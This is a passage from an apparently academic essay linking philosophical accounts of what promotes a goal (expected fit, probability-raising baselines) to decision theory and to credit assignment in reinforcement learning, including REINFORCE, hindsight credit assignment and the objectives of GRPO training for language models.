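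So only the first trade counts against probabilism, and how much it counts depends on why Annie wants the chocolate. If she likes eating it, then 49 bars are worth a lot to her and swapping them for the ticket is a terrible trade. DiPaolo and Behrends would recommend checking whether a related desire, such as wanting plenty of chocolate, explains our reaction. Suppose instead that she has promised a buyer exactly 100 bars, the buyer won't accept fewer, and she has no other use for them. Then her 49 bars are useless to her, and swapping them for a ticket seems an obvious means to her goal, though a poor one.

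Sharadin and Dellsén can agree about the buyer. They allow fit to depend on both what the agent wants and how much she cares about getting all of it, so the fit of 49 bars could be close to 0 for this Annie. Their formula then gives a sensible answer in both versions of the story. But the goal of having 100 bars is the same in both, so the goal alone doesn't determine the answer, and someone also has to specify how good it is to have 49.

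### A drug that cannot cure

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a medical case with the same structure. As Feldman retells it, Dr. Jill has three treatments for her patient, John. One is sure to relieve his illness without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and nobody knows which is which.

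One of the two risky drugs would have the best result, but Jill cannot use that fact to choose. According to Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Jackson's reason is that a fact can guide someone's choice only if it is somehow available to them when they choose. Jackson concludes that morality requires Jill to maximise expected moral utility, weighting the value of each outcome by her own degree of belief that it will happen. She should therefore give the safe drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would be better.

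Suppose a cure has a fit of 1, partial relief 0.8 and death 0. Each risky drug has an even chance of being the cure, so its expected fit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The safe drug's expected fit is 0.8. Ranking the drugs by the probability of a cure reverses the order, because each risky drug has a 0.5 chance of curing John and the safe drug has none.

Giving the safe drug is clearly the right choice, but it is less clear what it is a means to. It can't be a means to curing John, since it guarantees he won't be cured. If Jill's goal is "cure John" and partial relief fits that goal to degree 0.8, Sharadin and Dellsén's account implies that she promotes the goal by giving the safe drug rather than a risky one. Following the account would lead Jill to the right choice, but it is strange to count that choice as a means to curing John.

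There are two better answers. One is that Jill's real goal is John's health, which comes in degrees, and the safe drug is a means to that. The other is that she has two all-or-nothing goals, that John is at least relieved and that he is cured. The safe drug is a means to the first, and each risky drug is a means to the second. If the first goal has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, then a drug's total score is

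0.8 × P(at least relieved) + 0.2 × P(cured).

The safe drug scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and a risky drug scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. These scores equal the expected fits. A probabilist can therefore get the same result as expected fit by splitting the graded goal into steps, as with Agatha's series of goals, and can also say which step each drug is a means to. The probabilist still needs a source for the weights, which contain the same information as the fit of partial relief.

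### When the two views agree

For an all-or-nothing goal G, every outcome has a fit of either 1 or 0. Adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in which G holds gives

EF(A) = P(G | A) × 1 + P(not G | A) × 0 = P(G | A).

Expected fit then equals the probability of success, so the new account yields the same results as contrastive probabilism in the cases of Debbie's buttons and Bertie's marathon.

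The two views are sure to agree on every gamble only if the goal is all-or-nothing, with no outcome between complete failure and full success. Suppose there is an intermediate outcome with fit f, and the agent can either take it for certain or accept a gamble that gives full success with probability p and complete failure otherwise, where p is above 0 but below f. The views disagree because the certain outcome has the higher expected fit (f rather than p), while the gamble has the higher probability of full success (p rather than 0). Annie's first trade is a choice of this kind, with f = 0.49 and p = 0.01, and so is Jill's, with f = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

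This assumes that the probability is that of full success. If we use the probability of a different event, we can turn expected value back into a probability in many more cases. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of reaching a random target.

The proof is short. Suppose the outcome is a number X, such as Annie's number of bars, and that its utility U(X) never falls as X rises and stays between a lowest and a highest value. Rescale U so that it runs from 0 to 1, which does not change how it ranks gambles. It now has the form of a cumulative distribution function, the function that gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. (If U jumps, it must take the higher value at the jump.) So there is a random target T, which we can choose to be independent of X, such that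 P(T ≤ x) = U(x) for every x. Then, for an X with a list of separate possible values,

E[U(X)] = Σ P(X = x) × U(x)
= Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x)
= Σ P(X = x and T ≤ x)
= P(T ≤ X).

The third line follows from the second because X and T are independent. The last line is the probability that the outcome is at least as high as the target. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

In Annie's case, suppose somebody will draw a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and she succeeds if she has at least that many bars. She has to decide about the trades before the draw. In the first trade, keeping her 49 bars gives her a 0.49 chance of success, because they are enough if the number is 49 or lower. The lottery ticket gives her a 0.01 chance, because it gives her 100 bars, which are always enough, with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. In the second trade, keeping the tickets gives her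 a 0.49 chance, while taking one bar gives her a 0.01 chance, because one bar is enough only if the number is 1. Each of these four probabilities equals the expected fit of that option.

So an agent who maximises expected fit and one who maximises the probability of reaching a uniformly random target will always make the same choices about chocolate. If the target is instead fixed at 100, as in the story about the buyer, the second agent takes the ticket in the first trade. Likewise, Jill's scores are what they would be if there were a 0.8 chance that relief is good enough and a 0.2 chance that only a cure is.

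Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove a similar result for Savage's version of expected utility theory, where probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. They conclude that if an agent obeys Savage's axioms, nobody can tell whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what counts as success for the agent, and we cannot learn that from its choices between gambles.

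### How far the target result goes

Sometimes an agent really does face a random target. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that a commercial firm is usually unsure what its customers will require, whereas a government contractor often has exact specifications to meet. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be an imperfectly known threshold, what the agent would get by walking away from the choice, or a standard of what it is fair to expect, but they admit that none of these interpretations completely convinces them. If Annie just enjoys chocolate and likes more of it better, no number of bars counts as success for her. A random target can still represent her preferences correctly, even though she isn't aiming at it.

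The theorem also requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate this with investments whose returns depend on inflation. To add numbers to their example, suppose high and low inflation are equally likely. One portfolio returns 5% if inflation is high and nothing if it is low, and another does the reverse. The investor needs 8% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low. The first portfolio never meets the target, and the second meets it half the time. But each has an even chance of returning 5% or nothing, so any utility function that depends only on the return gives them the same expected utility. Maximising the probability of meeting a target is therefore the more general rule. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the target is independent.

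We can't rescale a utility function to run from 0 to 1 if it has no upper limit. Suppose Rhys the dealer wants as many bicycles as possible and values each one as much as the last. No number of bicycles gives him complete success, so no outcome can have a fit of 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi deal with this by restricting the range of prizes. If no raffle offers more than twenty bicycles, we can give twenty a fit of 1 and one a fit of 0.05, and the ranking of the raffles stays the same.

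Outcomes with several separate features cause another problem. Suppose Rhys wants a bicycle or a bus pass, and either would satisfy him completely. If we set a target for each and count him as successful only when he meets both, then both targets must always be zero, because either item alone is always enough. But then he would wrongly count as successful with neither. We can fix this case by requiring him to meet only one of the two targets, but *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several features cannot be expressed with targets for the features at all. The theorem still applies if the agent can rank whole outcomes from worst to best and we place a single target somewhere in that ranking.

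### Changing the scale

Expected fit depends on the size of F's values as well as their order. Sharadin and Dellsén require only that F is 0 for complete frustration, 1 for complete satisfaction, and higher for better fit. Many functions meet these conditions, and which action promotes the goal can depend on which function is used.

In Annie's first trade, the ticket wins if the fit of 49 bars is below 0.01. Dividing the number of bars by 100 gives 0.49, but we could raise that fraction to a power. The sixth power is about 0.014 and the seventh is about 0.007, so the ticket wins at the seventh power. This is like asking Annie to match a target set by the highest of seven random draws instead of a single draw. In her second trade, the bar wins if its fit is above 0.49. Taking the seventh root of the original scale does this, since the seventh root of 0.01 is about 0.52. Both new scales rank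 the outcomes in the same order as the original.

Sharadin and Dellsén say that Annie's preferences would have to be extreme or peculiar to produce these results. That is a fair reply for the chocolate trades, which they designed to be lopsided, but it doesn't work for closer trades. If Annie could swap her 49 bars for a 40% chance of 100, she should refuse on the original scale, where the scores are 0.49 and 0.40. If we square the scale, the fit of 49 bars drops to 0.24, below the gamble's 0.40, and she should accept. Jill's choice is also fairly sensitive to the scale, because the safe drug has the higher expected fit only if partial relief has a fit above 0.5. If the safe drug leaves John in considerable pain, 0.4 might be as reasonable as 0.8.

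For some goals, no scale is the obvious one to start from. Sharadin's example of someone who wants to live forever is a good test, because any finite lifespan is 0% of eternity. If fit were literally the proportion of the desire satisfied, a pill that added a thousand years would achieve nothing. We can avoid that with a scale such as

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h),

where t is the number of extra years and h is the number of years it takes to get halfway to a fit of 1. This rises with every extra year and approaches 1 as t grows. But someone has to choose h. Suppose the choice is between a pill that certainly adds 1,000 years and one that either adds 10,000 or kills at once, with even odds. If h is 100, the safe pill is much better. If h is 10,000, the risky one is.

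| Choice | Expected fits on one scale | Expected fits on another scale with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 49 bars, or take a 1% chance of 100 | 0.49 against 0.01 | 0.007 against 0.01 (seventh power) |
| Keep 49 of 100 tickets, or take one bar | 0.49 against 0.01 | 0.49 against 0.52 (seventh root) |
| Give the safe drug, or a risky one | 0.8 against 0.5 | 0.4 against 0.5 (relief counts for 0.4) |
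| Live 1,000 more years, or take an even chance of 10,000 | 0.999 against 0.5 (h = 100) | 0.07 against 0.25 (h = 10,000) |

Some verdicts survive every change of scale. To see which, we can write expected fit for Annie as a sum over numbers of bars, from 1 to 100:

EF(A) = Σ [F(k) − F(k − 1)] × P(at least k bars | A).

The first factor, the extra fit from the k-th bar, is always positive. So if action A gives at least as good a chance as B of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some level, then A has the higher expected fit however we choose F. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi list several equivalent ways to state it. If A is more likely to reach one level and B another, each has the higher expected fit for some choice of F, because we can put nearly all of the fit at the level it is more likely to reach.

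Buying a lottery ticket with otherwise useless money passes this test when compared with doing nothing. So does Agatha's stronger pill when compared with her weaker one, since it is certain to frustrate 51 desires instead of 50. Her case was the main reason for moving from probability to fit, and it needs only the ordering of outcomes by fit. The choices in the table all fail the test. For example, keeping 49 bars gives Annie a better chance of having at least one bar, while the ticket gives her a better chance of having at least 50. In such cases, the verdict depends entirely on how much fit the first 49 bars add and how much the rest add.

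Decision theorists have a standard way to fix such a scale. As Bordley and LiCalzi explain, the utility of an outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If Annie would be equally happy with 49 bars or a 30% chance of 100, then 49 bars have a utility of 0.3. We could use the same number as their fit, but then expected fit could not explain why she should refuse to trade her 49 bars for a 1% chance of 100. We would have set the fit at 0.3 because she already prefers the bars to any chance below 30%. The method is still useful for more complicated gambles, since a few such comparisons determine how she should rank all the others if she obeys the axioms of expected utility.

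In reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the scale by choosing the rewards. If a program in Annie's place receives a final reward of k/100 for ending with k bars, keeping 49 bars has the higher action value. If the reward is (k/100)⁷, the lottery ticket has the higher action value, even though both reward functions rank the possible numbers of bars in the same order.

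## What reward training strengthens

A designer's rewards determine the value of every action, but a program starts training without that information and has to learn by trial and error. In policy-gradient methods, a large family of learning rules, the program samples an action from its policy, observes the return, and makes that action more likely in proportion to the return minus a baseline. As in the dispute about promotion, results are compared against the baseline, but here the baseline is a number that the designer picks or the program estimates.

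### From expected return to an update

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the rule from the objective. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and τ for a whole episode. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where P(τ) is the probability of the episode under the policy and R(τ) is its return. To improve the policy, we need the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ). There are far too many possible episodes to add up, and the sum is not an average over episodes, so the program cannot estimate it by running a few. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P solves this problem by turning the sum into an average:

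∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ).

The program can estimate the gradient of expected reward by running some episodes and averaging R(τ) ∇log P(τ). It can do this without a model of the environment's probabilities. P(τ) is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because θ does not affect them. Ronald Williams published the resulting rule, REINFORCE, in 1992.

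The rule is easiest to follow for a single choice. Suppose the program keeps a score θₐ for each action a, and picks a with a probability π(a) proportional to e raised to that score. If it samples a and gets return R, then with baseline b and step size α, REINFORCE

- raises the score of a by α(R − b)(1 − π(a)), and
- lowers the score of every other action c by α(R − b)π(c).

If R is less than b, the score of a falls and the others rise.

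Suppose a program in Bertie's place receives a reward of 1 for finishing the marathon and 0 otherwise. At first it trains regularly with probability 0.02, sporadically with probability 0.08, and not at all with probability 0.90. In one episode it trains sporadically and finishes. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, the score for sporadic training rises by 0.092 and the score for not training falls by 0.09. The score for regular training falls by 0.002, even though it is the best option, because this episode contained no evidence about it.

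### Why the baseline drops out

Subtracting a baseline has no effect on the expected update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the action. *KL for a KL* (2026) gives the standard proof. The baseline's contribution to the average is −b times

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Shen and colleagues show that the same argument lets the program ignore rewards it received before acting, since those are already fixed when it picks the action. The argument fails if the baseline b can vary with the action. For example, a baseline equal to Q would cancel the whole expected update.

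For the program with a score per action, we can calculate the expected update directly. The score of a rises when the program samples a, and falls when it samples something else, so with b = 0 the average change is

α π(a)(1 − π(a)) Q(a) − α π(a) Σ π(c) Q(c), summing over the other actions c,

= α π(a) [Q(a) − V].

The advantage Q − V appears in the update even if the designer doesn't subtract V. One action can gain probability only if others lose it, so the update depends on how each action's value compares with the policy's average, whatever baseline the designer picks.

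*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a way to train two language models, a Thinker and a solver, that work on problems together. The Thinker's credit is the reward for their joint answer minus the reward the solver gets alone. The solver's reward when it works alone does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it is an ordinary baseline, although subtracting it resembles Schroeder's comparison with doing nothing. Unless a later step rescales the credits, the subtraction does not change the Thinker's expected update, and each of the Thinker's possible outputs is still compared with the average of the others.

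The factor π(a) in the expected update makes the program slow to learn about actions it rarely takes. It can also cause an action with a slightly positive advantage to lose probability if a more common action's score grows faster. A variant, the natural policy gradient, avoids both problems by dividing the update by π(a). For small steps, the logarithm of each action's probability then changes on average by α times its advantage, so actions with positive advantages become more likely and the rest become less likely.

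### What the baseline does affect

Designers usually subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of V, to reduce noise. This often helps, but *ABC* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. If the program picks the good action with probability p, the variance of the update is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with V as the baseline. When p is 0.1, the baseline lowers the variance from about 0.073 to 0.058. When p is 0.9, it raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.058, because the rare bad action now causes a large update instead of none.

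Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can also determine what the program finally learns. They trained programs on the same kind of choice with the natural policy gradient and a baseline of −1. Even a reward of 0 was above this baseline, so the program became more likely to repeat whichever action it had just tried, good or bad. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the programs settled on the worse action.

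Chung and colleagues also proved that, in a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the least noise can leave the program stuck on an inferior action, while a noisier one leads it to the best action with probability 1. The least noisy baseline can be lower than 0.7, in which case trying the second-best action reinforces it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves, however, that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy when V is the baseline. V helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing the variance, which is unbounded with or without V.

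So the invariance proof covers the average update from a given policy, but not the result of a long run of noisy updates, in which each update changes what the program will try next. The proof also assumes that the program learns from actions chosen by its current policy π. If the actions come from another policy μ and the update doesn't correct for the difference, the sum that was zero becomes μ(a) − π(a) for the score of a, and lowering the baseline by δ adds a pull of strength δ towards μ. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets a published method that shifts the baseline in this way as adding a term that makes the program imitate its data.

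### Success and failure

With a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. The advantage of an action is therefore

A(a) = P(success | a) − P(success),

where the second term is the probability of success under the current policy, just before the program picks an action. The advantage is positive if and only if the action makes success more likely than it was beforehand. This has the form of Lin's baseline. The match is a derivation from the definitions, not a claim that Lin or the other philosophers make. It also depends on reading the difference in probability as the action's own effect, which is safe only if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

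We can now replay Bertie's marathon as training. Under the initial policy, the average chance of finishing is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 0.036.

Suppose that the program later has the habits of the conscientious Bertie, whose average chance is 0.856. Subtracting each average from the chance of finishing gives the advantages:

| Action | Chance of finishing | Initial probability | Initial advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
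|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 0.95 | 0.02 | +0.914 | 0.88 | +0.094 |
| Sporadic training | 0.2 | 0.08 | +0.164 | 0.10 | −0.656 |
| No training | 0.001 | 0.90 | −0.035 | 0.02 | −0.855 |

Sporadic training has a positive advantage while the program mostly does nothing, but the advantage turns negative once regular training becomes common enough to raise the policy's average above 0.2. If the program follows the natural policy gradient in very small steps with no noise, its probability of training sporadically rises from 0.08 to a peak of about 0.106 and then falls towards zero.

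The weight of a single episode shifts in a similar way. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that when the baseline is the success rate p, a success has weight 1 − p and a failure has weight −p. One finished marathon therefore counts about 27 times as much as one failure under the initial policy, while a failure counts about six times as much as a success under the later policy.

### Advantages that vanish

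Subtracting the same average from every action's value never changes the ranking of the actions. Sharadin and Dellsén consider a contrastive version of Lin's view that uses this fact. On this version, doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it would cause the larger increase in the goal's probability. The probability beforehand is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and only the difference in Q remains. They suggest that this version arguably abandons Lin's central idea of comparing different times in the actual world instead of different possible worlds.

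The advantage of the best action shrinks as the program learns to take it. Elson describes a case with two buttons, of which only A works, and on Lin's view Debbie's reason in that case shrinks in the same way. If the program presses A with probability p, the advantage of A is 1 − p and the expected change in A's score is αp(1 − p), so both approach zero as p approaches 1.

Elson's objection to a shrinking advantage is fair against an account of reasons, but the shrinking isn't a defect in a learning rule. The advantage measures how much the program would gain by taking an action more often, so it is zero for A if the program already presses A every time. But it is also zero for C if the program always presses C, since the program's average return is then 0 and C earns 0. A zero advantage can therefore mean that the program has learned the right habit, or that it has a bad habit and never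 tries anything else. To tell these cases apart, we need Q, which is 1 for A and 0 for C whatever the program usually does.

So training's use of something like Lin's baseline gives Lin little support in the dispute about reasons. It would be odd to justify an action by how unlikely we were to do it. But we should expect an explanation of how behaviour changes to depend on current habits.

### Comparing with the other actions

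Finlay compares an action with not doing it. For a program with a random policy, a natural reading of "not doing it" is the average over the other actions, each weighted by how likely the policy is to pick it when it does not pick a. Let M be that average. Then

V = π(a) Q(a) + (1 − π(a)) M.

Subtracting both sides from Q(a) gives Q(a) − V = (1 − π(a)) (Q(a) − M), and so

Q(a) − M = A(a) / (1 − π(a)).

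Since 1 − π(a) is positive unless the program is certain to take a, Finlay's comparison has the same sign as Lin's. Finlay's comparison is −0.656/0.90, or about −0.729, for conscientious Bertie's sporadic training, and 0.164/0.92, or about +0.178, for the initial policy.

The sizes can differ greatly, though. With the two buttons, Finlay's comparison for A is 1 for every p below 1, so the reason does not weaken as the habit forms. When p reaches 1, the comparison is undefined, because the policy no longer specifies what the program would do instead.

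The agreement in sign depends on this reading of Finlay. In the original story, Debbie would certainly have pressed B if she had not pressed A, but one could still hold that there had been some chance of her pressing C. Pressing A would then raise the chance of success above what it was beforehand, but not above what it would have been if she had not pressed A. A policy's probabilities do not separately specify what the program would have done if it had not taken a given action.

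### Returns that come in degrees

For graded returns, the advantage is again a matter of raising probabilities, but each probability now has a weight. Let z range over the possible returns. By definition, Q(a) = Σ z P(z | a) and V = Σ z P(z), so

A(a) = Σ z [P(z | a) − P(z)]
= Σ z × P(z) × [P(z | a)/P(z) − 1].

The expression in square brackets on the last line is positive if the action makes that return more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. An action's credit is the sum of these changes, weighted by the size of each return and how often it occurs. Crediting an action for raising expected value therefore means crediting it for raising the probability of each return, weighted by that return's value. With a pass-or-fail reward, only z = 1 contributes, and the formula reduces to P(success | a) − P(success).

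Consider the program that buys raffle tickets for the bicycle dealer, with a reward of 1 per bicycle, and suppose it enters each raffle half the time. It wins one bicycle with probability 0.05 and twenty with probability 0.01. Entering the first raffle doubles its chance of winning one and removes its chance of winning twenty, so the advantage is

1 × 0.05 × (2 − 1) + 20 × 0.01 × (0 − 1) = 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15.

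For the second raffle, both signs are reversed and the advantage is +0.15. The program learns to enter the second raffle because entering makes a rare but large return more likely, even though it makes a win of any kind less likely.

The formula determines how much credit an action gets overall, but not how much of it is for each outcome, because that depends on which return we count as zero. If winning no bicycles counts as zero, the second raffle gets 0.20 for the chance of twenty bicycles and −0.05 for the lost chance of one. If we subtract 1 from every return, winning one bicycle counts as 0 and winning none counts as −1, so the second raffle gets 0.19 for the chance of twenty bicycles and −0.04 for the higher chance of none. The total is 0.15 in both cases because the changes in probability add up to zero, so any constant subtracted from every return cancels, just as a baseline does.

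### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues gave this identity a practical use in 2019. Instead of predicting what will follow an action, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from an outcome and estimate which action probably preceded it. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | z) / π(a) = P(z | a) / P(z),

so the ratio in the formula for the advantage is also the ratio between an action's probability in hindsight and its probability under the policy. Under Bertie's initial policy, sporadic training has a probability of 0.08. Among the episodes in which the program finishes the marathon, it trained sporadically in about 44.6%. The ratio is about 5.6, which is also 0.2 divided by 0.036. Harutyunyan and colleagues call an action "instrumental" to reaching a state if this ratio is above 1.

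The main benefit of the hindsight method is that the program can learn from one episode about actions it did not take. In one experiment, the program could either follow a long chain of states to a goal or take a shortcut. When it seldom took the shortcut, ordinary methods had few episodes for estimating the shortcut's advantage. The hindsight method also used episodes where the program reached the goal by the long route, and its estimates were more accurate.

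Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose a version that inverts the ratio and uses only episodes containing the action. It requires that the action could lead to every possible return. The raffles violate this condition because the first can never yield twenty bicycles. With even odds of entering either raffle, the inverted formula gives the first an advantage of 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.05, but the correct value is −0.15. The estimate is wrong because it uses only episodes from the first raffle, where the larger prize never appears.

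Meulemans, Schug and colleagues reported in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023) that this inverted version is biased in many environments. They also found a different problem with applying hindsight to states. A state often records how the program got there. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, each action was necessary for reaching exactly that state, so every action gets credit for every later reward. The method then performs no better than REINFORCE.

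Suppose a program fetches Fischer's letter half the time, otherwise waits for somebody to bring it, and gets a reward of 1 for reading it. Fetching doesn't affect whether it reads the letter. But if we treat "read after fetching" and "read after waiting" as separate outcomes, fetching doubles the chance of the first and rules out the second. Fetching then gets a credit of +1 in half the episodes and −1 in the rest. The average is zero, which is correct, but the variation adds a lot of unnecessary noise to the program's learning.

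Meulemans and colleagues therefore apply the ratio to rewards, or to learned features of the objects that produce them. They call P(outcome | a)/P(outcome) − 1 an action's contribution coefficient, and use expected counts instead of probabilities for outcomes that can recur. In their main test, a program could pick up a key, then spent a long time collecting apples of varying value, and finally could use the key to reach a treasure. Picking up the key has a coefficient of zero for the apples, so their random values no longer obscure its contribution to the treasure. With 100 steps between picking up the key and using it, programs given exact coefficients soon learned to pick it up, while programs given exact hindsight ratios for states did barely better than with REINFORCE.

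Both methods give the correct expected update when the ratios are correct. How we describe the outcome changes the noise and what the action seems to be a means to. Almost any action raises the probability of some outcome if that outcome is described in enough detail. Fischer's distinction between affecting how something happens and affecting whether it happens therefore matters in practice to anyone designing a learning rule.

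### Credit in language-model agents

Language-model agents often take dozens of steps, such as searching a website or moving objects in a simulated house, and receive a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. GRPO, a popular training method, runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's reward compares with the group's average (it also rescales this difference, which changes the objective). A useless step in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The useless step's credit averages out to zero over enough attempts, but this can take many of them.

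*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced the hindsight approach to these agents. The method runs the language model a second time, with the outcome included, to estimate how probable each action was in hindsight. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second run in tasks where each action has a definite result. In such tasks, the hindsight ratio is the chance of success from the new state divided by the chance from the old one. *GraphHCA* estimates these chances by merging identical states from many attempts into a graph and working backwards from the successes and failures. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO and by up to 4.7 points over the best rival method that gives credit to individual steps.

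Zhu and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio as a step's credit. This has the same sign as the change in probability and ranks the actions from a given state in the same order, but its size differs. A step that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% gets as much credit as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, although the advantages are 0.01 and 0.4. They then score each step by comparing its credit with the average for steps taken from the same state. The average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so a step that slightly reduces the chance of success can still earn above-average credit. Their method adds this score to the credit for the whole attempt, which helps keep training tied to actual success.

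*Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* describes another approach, which masks a span of the model's reasoning, measures how far the probability of the answer drops, and gives more weight to spans that cause a larger drop. A calculation such as "23 + 45 = 68" should get more weight than "Let me think". The method improved results on grade-school mathematics problems for three models, and inverting the weights made results worse, which is good evidence that the weights contain useful information. But the weights measure support for the model's answer, which is not always correct. Multiplying the update by weights that depend on the action can also change its average, which subtracting a baseline cannot do.

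### Learners that need no baseline

Some reinforcement learning programs do not adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A value-based learner estimates Q for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

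r + γ × (the highest estimated Q in s′).

This rule has no equivalent of the baselines in the dispute about promotion. A Q-learner with accurate estimates for Bertie's options has the values 0.95, 0.2 and 0.001, and picks regular training whether its past habits were lazy or conscientious. Its choice depends only on the ranking of these values, so whether sporadic training promotes finishing the marathon doesn't affect what the program does. Elson says this ranking already settles what there is most reason to do.

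The Q in a policy gradient is the average reward that follows an action under the program's current policy, whereas the Q in Q-learning assumes that the program will always choose the best available action afterward. Suppose, in Professor Procrastinate's case, that the reward is 1 if somebody reviews the book. If he declines the invitation, there is a 30% chance that the editor finds somebody else. If he accepts, he can certainly write the review, but at present he does so only 10% of the time. For a program with his habits that accepts half the invitations, the average chance of success is 0.2, and accepting has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The policy gradient therefore makes the program less likely to accept, at least until it has learned to write the review more than 30% of the time after accepting. Once a Q-learner has discovered that writing the review earns the reward, it gives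 accepting a value of 1 (with no discounting), however rarely it has written one.

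## Training objectives that do not average reward

REINFORCE and Q-learning are both designed to maximize expected return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a slightly different objective because it rescales rewards within each group of attempts. The difference matters when a language model trains on many prompts and gets a pass-or-fail reward for each answer.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular prompt correctly. If there is only one prompt, p, log p and any other increasing function of p rank policies in the same order. But with several prompts, an update can raise p for one and lower it for another, and whether that counts as an improvement can depend on which function is maximised.

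### What the popular methods maximise

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximise the average of h(p) over prompts, where p is the probability of success on a prompt and h is an increasing function. The methods differ only in h. For REINFORCE, h(p) = p, so the objective is the average probability of success.

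In rejection sampling, the program samples several answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. If p is the probability that the model answers correctly and π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y, the gradient of p is the sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) over the correct answers. Dividing this gradient by p gives the average of ∇log π(y) among correct answers, which rejection sampling estimates. Since ∇p/p = ∇log p, the method maximises log p. The match is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. With a fixed number of samples it is approximate, because the program sometimes finds no correct answer and skips the prompt.

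GRPO divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward, this is √(p(1 − p)), so in a large group the expected update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

GRPO therefore maximises the arcsine of the square root of p. Davis and Recht say they are not sure why this would be a good scale.

The slope of h determines how much a small improvement on a prompt counts. For REINFORCE the slope is always 1. When h is log p, the slope is 1/p, which is 100 when p is 0.01 and about 1 when p is 0.99. For GRPO the slope is about 10 at both values of p, so very easy prompts get as much extra weight as very hard ones.

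Suppose an update raises the probability of success on one prompt from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers it on another from 0.90 to 0.85. The table also includes pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds.

| Objective | Function of p | Change on the hard prompt | Change on the easy prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | p | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | +1.609 | −0.057 | +1.552 |
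| GRPO | arcsin √p | +0.125 | −0.076 | +0.049 |
| pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | +0.259 | −0.0000002 | +0.259 |

The update lowers average reward but raises the other three objectives. If the easy prompt had instead fallen from 0.99 to 0.93, the update would have lowered the GRPO objective too, because the drop on that prompt would have been 0.168 on GRPO's scale. The logarithmic objective and pass@8 would still have risen.

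Whether the update is a means to success depends on what we count as success. It lowers the probability of answering a randomly chosen prompt correctly on the first try from 0.455 to 0.45, but raises the probability of answering correctly within eight tries from about 0.54 to 0.67.

### Expected scores for groups of attempts

A single answer is either right or wrong, so its expected reward is a linear function of p, whatever rewards we attach to the two results. Since log p is not linear, it cannot be the expected reward for a single answer. But a group of answers can have many results, so we can use groups to write these objectives as expected values again.

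Davis and Recht give a formula for the h that a method maximises when it samples M answers per prompt. It follows from their formula that h(p) is the average of a score that depends only on how many of the M answers are correct. In rejection sampling, the first correct answer adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. With two answers, for example, the expected score is

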